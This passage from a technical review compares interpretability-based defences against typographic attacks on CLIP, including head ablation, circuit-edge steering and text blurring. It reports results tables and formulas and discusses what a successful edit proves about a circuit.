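*A<sub>j</sub>* is the head's attention to the patch, *V<sub>j</sub>* is how far the patch's contribution points in the chosen direction, and *F* is the attention-weighted average of these contributions. A patch scores highly if the head attends to it and it contributes more than average. Heads whose positive scores fall mainly on text count as text heads. The same group's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) replaces the random directions with features from a transcoder trained to treat each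 head separately. In both papers, the researchers disable a head by making the summary token attend only to itself.

The table compares these methods with Defense-Prefix, which leaves the image side of CLIP alone and learns an extra token to add to the captions. The figures are averages over five CLIP models:

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with sticky notes | Pictures with text edited in |
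|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen with random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Heads chosen with learned features | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| As above, but off only when unusually active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 76.2% |

Dyslexify does somewhat better with more data. Hufe and colleagues' own results average 68.5% on the sticky notes. Learned features were no better than random directions for choosing heads, and the defence doesn't depend on them, though they may help people understand what a head does.

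The benefit almost disappears in larger models that use a vision encoder to answer questions about images. When Liu and colleagues disabled text heads in seven of these models, average accuracy on attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points. Such models take the final state of every patch as input, so text in an image can affect the answer without passing through a summary token. Hufe and colleagues had warned that this might limit their method.

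### Subtracting text along a circuit's edges

Żukowska and colleagues make a milder change to a component's output than setting it to zero. They first use Vi-CD to find the edges that carry the attack, comparing pictures that contain text with the same pictures without it. They do this for 13 words that often fooled CLIP, such as "orange" and "espresso".

For each component that sends a signal along these edges, they estimate a text direction *v* at each patch position. If *h* is the component's output at that position, then

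*v* = average over the picture pairs of (*h*<sub>text</sub>/‖*h*<sub>text</sub>‖ − *h*<sub>plain</sub>/‖*h*<sub>plain</sub>‖)

On a new picture, they measure how much of this direction the output contains and subtract some of it:

*c* = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

new *h* = *h* − α × max(0, *c*) × *v*

The steering strength α sets how much of *h*'s component along *v* to remove. (The paper adds a tiny constant to ‖*v*‖² to avoid division by zero.) Suppose that *v* is (1, 2) and *h* is (4, 3). The dot product is 10 and ‖*v*‖² is 5, so *c* is 2. With α = 1, the new output is (2, −1), which has no component in the text direction. With α = 0.5, it is (3, 1). If *h* pointed away from *v*, *c* would be negative and the output would stay the same.

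Żukowska and colleagues tested three kinds of attack: one large text, many small texts, and text around the border (a bezel). They measured attack success as the share of images for which CLIP's top prediction was the written word.

| | Large text | Small texts | Bezel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, before → after | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
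| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers report results at the steering strength that reduces attack success by 90%, so accuracy is a more informative measure of the edit than the fall in attack success. For large text, the edit recovers about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.2 points. For bezels, it recovers less than half and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 7.2 points. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that this drop is larger for bezels because they alter the picture more.

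The paper reports results separately for each word. If each circuit was tested only against its own word, a defender would have to know the word in advance. Testing the "orange" circuit on pictures labelled "zebra" would show whether the edit removes text in general or only the idea of an orange.

### Captions with weapons added

Żukowska and colleagues also used steering on RoCOCO, a benchmark in which a model must find the right caption for a photograph. Some captions contain added words for dangerous things, such as weapons. CLIP ranked a manipulated caption among its top choices for 11.68% of harmless photographs.

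The researchers traced circuits for three weapon classes and subtracted the matching directions from CLIP's processing of the photographs. As a control, they steered the same number of random edges:

| Circuit | Errors after steering the circuit | Errors after steering random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% |

Steering random edges produced about 40% of the improvement, so only the rest is evidence for the circuits. The edit didn't harm ordinary retrieval. With the rifle circuit steered, CLIP put the correct caption first for 43.5% of photographs, up from 40.4%. But the most likely side effect, that CLIP becomes worse at recognising real weapons, would hardly affect these scores.

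### Auditing a misclassified photograph

An edit can also help diagnose a single mistake. ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues traced the photograph's circuits in the network's last block, then measured how the schipperke logit changed when they set each circuit's units to zero and when they doubled them.

When Kwon and colleagues zeroed circuits, this logit rose most for the one whose top images resembled soccer balls. Among the circuits they doubled, the most helpful represented schipperkes and black objects. They conclude that the soccer-ball circuit contributed strongly to the mistake.

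This is plausible, but the test adds little to reading the weights. After its last block, ResNet-50 only averages each unit's activation map and computes each logit as a fixed weighted sum of the averages. If the edited units are the block's outputs, a unit with an average of 3 and a weight of −0.5 lowers the schipperke logit by 1.5, and zeroing it must raise the logit by the same amount. The result identifies units that lower the schipperke logit, but not what in the photograph activated them. Covering parts of the photograph and watching the soccer-ball circuit would help find the cause. It would also help to know whether any edit changed the network's answer, since a higher schipperke logit may still be lower than the soccer-ball logit.

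### What a successful edit proves about the circuit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit doesn't show that the explanation behind it is right, that the chosen component was necessary, or that it was the best place to intervene. In the language models tested, the strength of a tracing method's evidence for a location was unrelated to how well an edit there worked.

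Typographic attacks are a good illustration, because a defence can block text at many points between the pixels and the answer. Hufe and colleagues tested a defence that needs no knowledge of CLIP, using standard software to find and blur the text in each picture. Blurring gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify on attacked ImageNet pictures for all five models (79.6% against 68.8% in one case), and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues note that blurring adds computation for every picture and explains nothing about the model. Both points are fair, but the comparison still shows that a defence can succeed without a correct account of how CLIP processes text in pictures.

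Edits inside CLIP also work at different depths. Dyslexify's highest-scoring heads are all in the second half of the network, while Żukowska and colleagues reduced attack success by steering only early layers. The two findings are compatible, since early layers have to detect the letters before later heads can copy the word to the summary token. But a successful edit at either depth doesn't show that CLIP processes written words only there.

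Random controls rule out the explanation that any disturbance of the same size would have helped. Żukowska and colleagues ran two such controls for their text circuits. Steering random edges, some of which may belong to the circuit, reduced attack success by a smaller amount and less consistently than steering the circuit's edges. Steering only edges outside the circuit didn't reduce attack success until the model's general performance had dropped sharply, and sometimes increased it. The circuit's edges therefore matter more than most others. As with the icon circuits in CLIP, a harder control would use edges outside the circuit whose signals change just as much when text appears. The traffic-light experiment has no random control for CLIP, so it provides weaker evidence about the traffic-light circuit, even though the gain in accuracy is much larger.

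Other evidence besides the success of the defence supports the idea that Dyslexify's heads carry text to the summary token. If they do, making them attend more to the patches should strengthen the attack and making them attend less should weaken it, and Hufe and colleagues found both effects. Switching the heads off should also make CLIP worse at reading, and it lowered accuracy on a word-recognition benchmark by 8 to 30 percentage points. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model was also unusually active on some ordinary photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks and copyright tags.

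Researchers could run the same tests on Rajaram and colleagues' text circuit. Doubling its units should make CLIP follow misleading text more often, and removing them should make CLIP worse at reading words unrelated to traffic lights.
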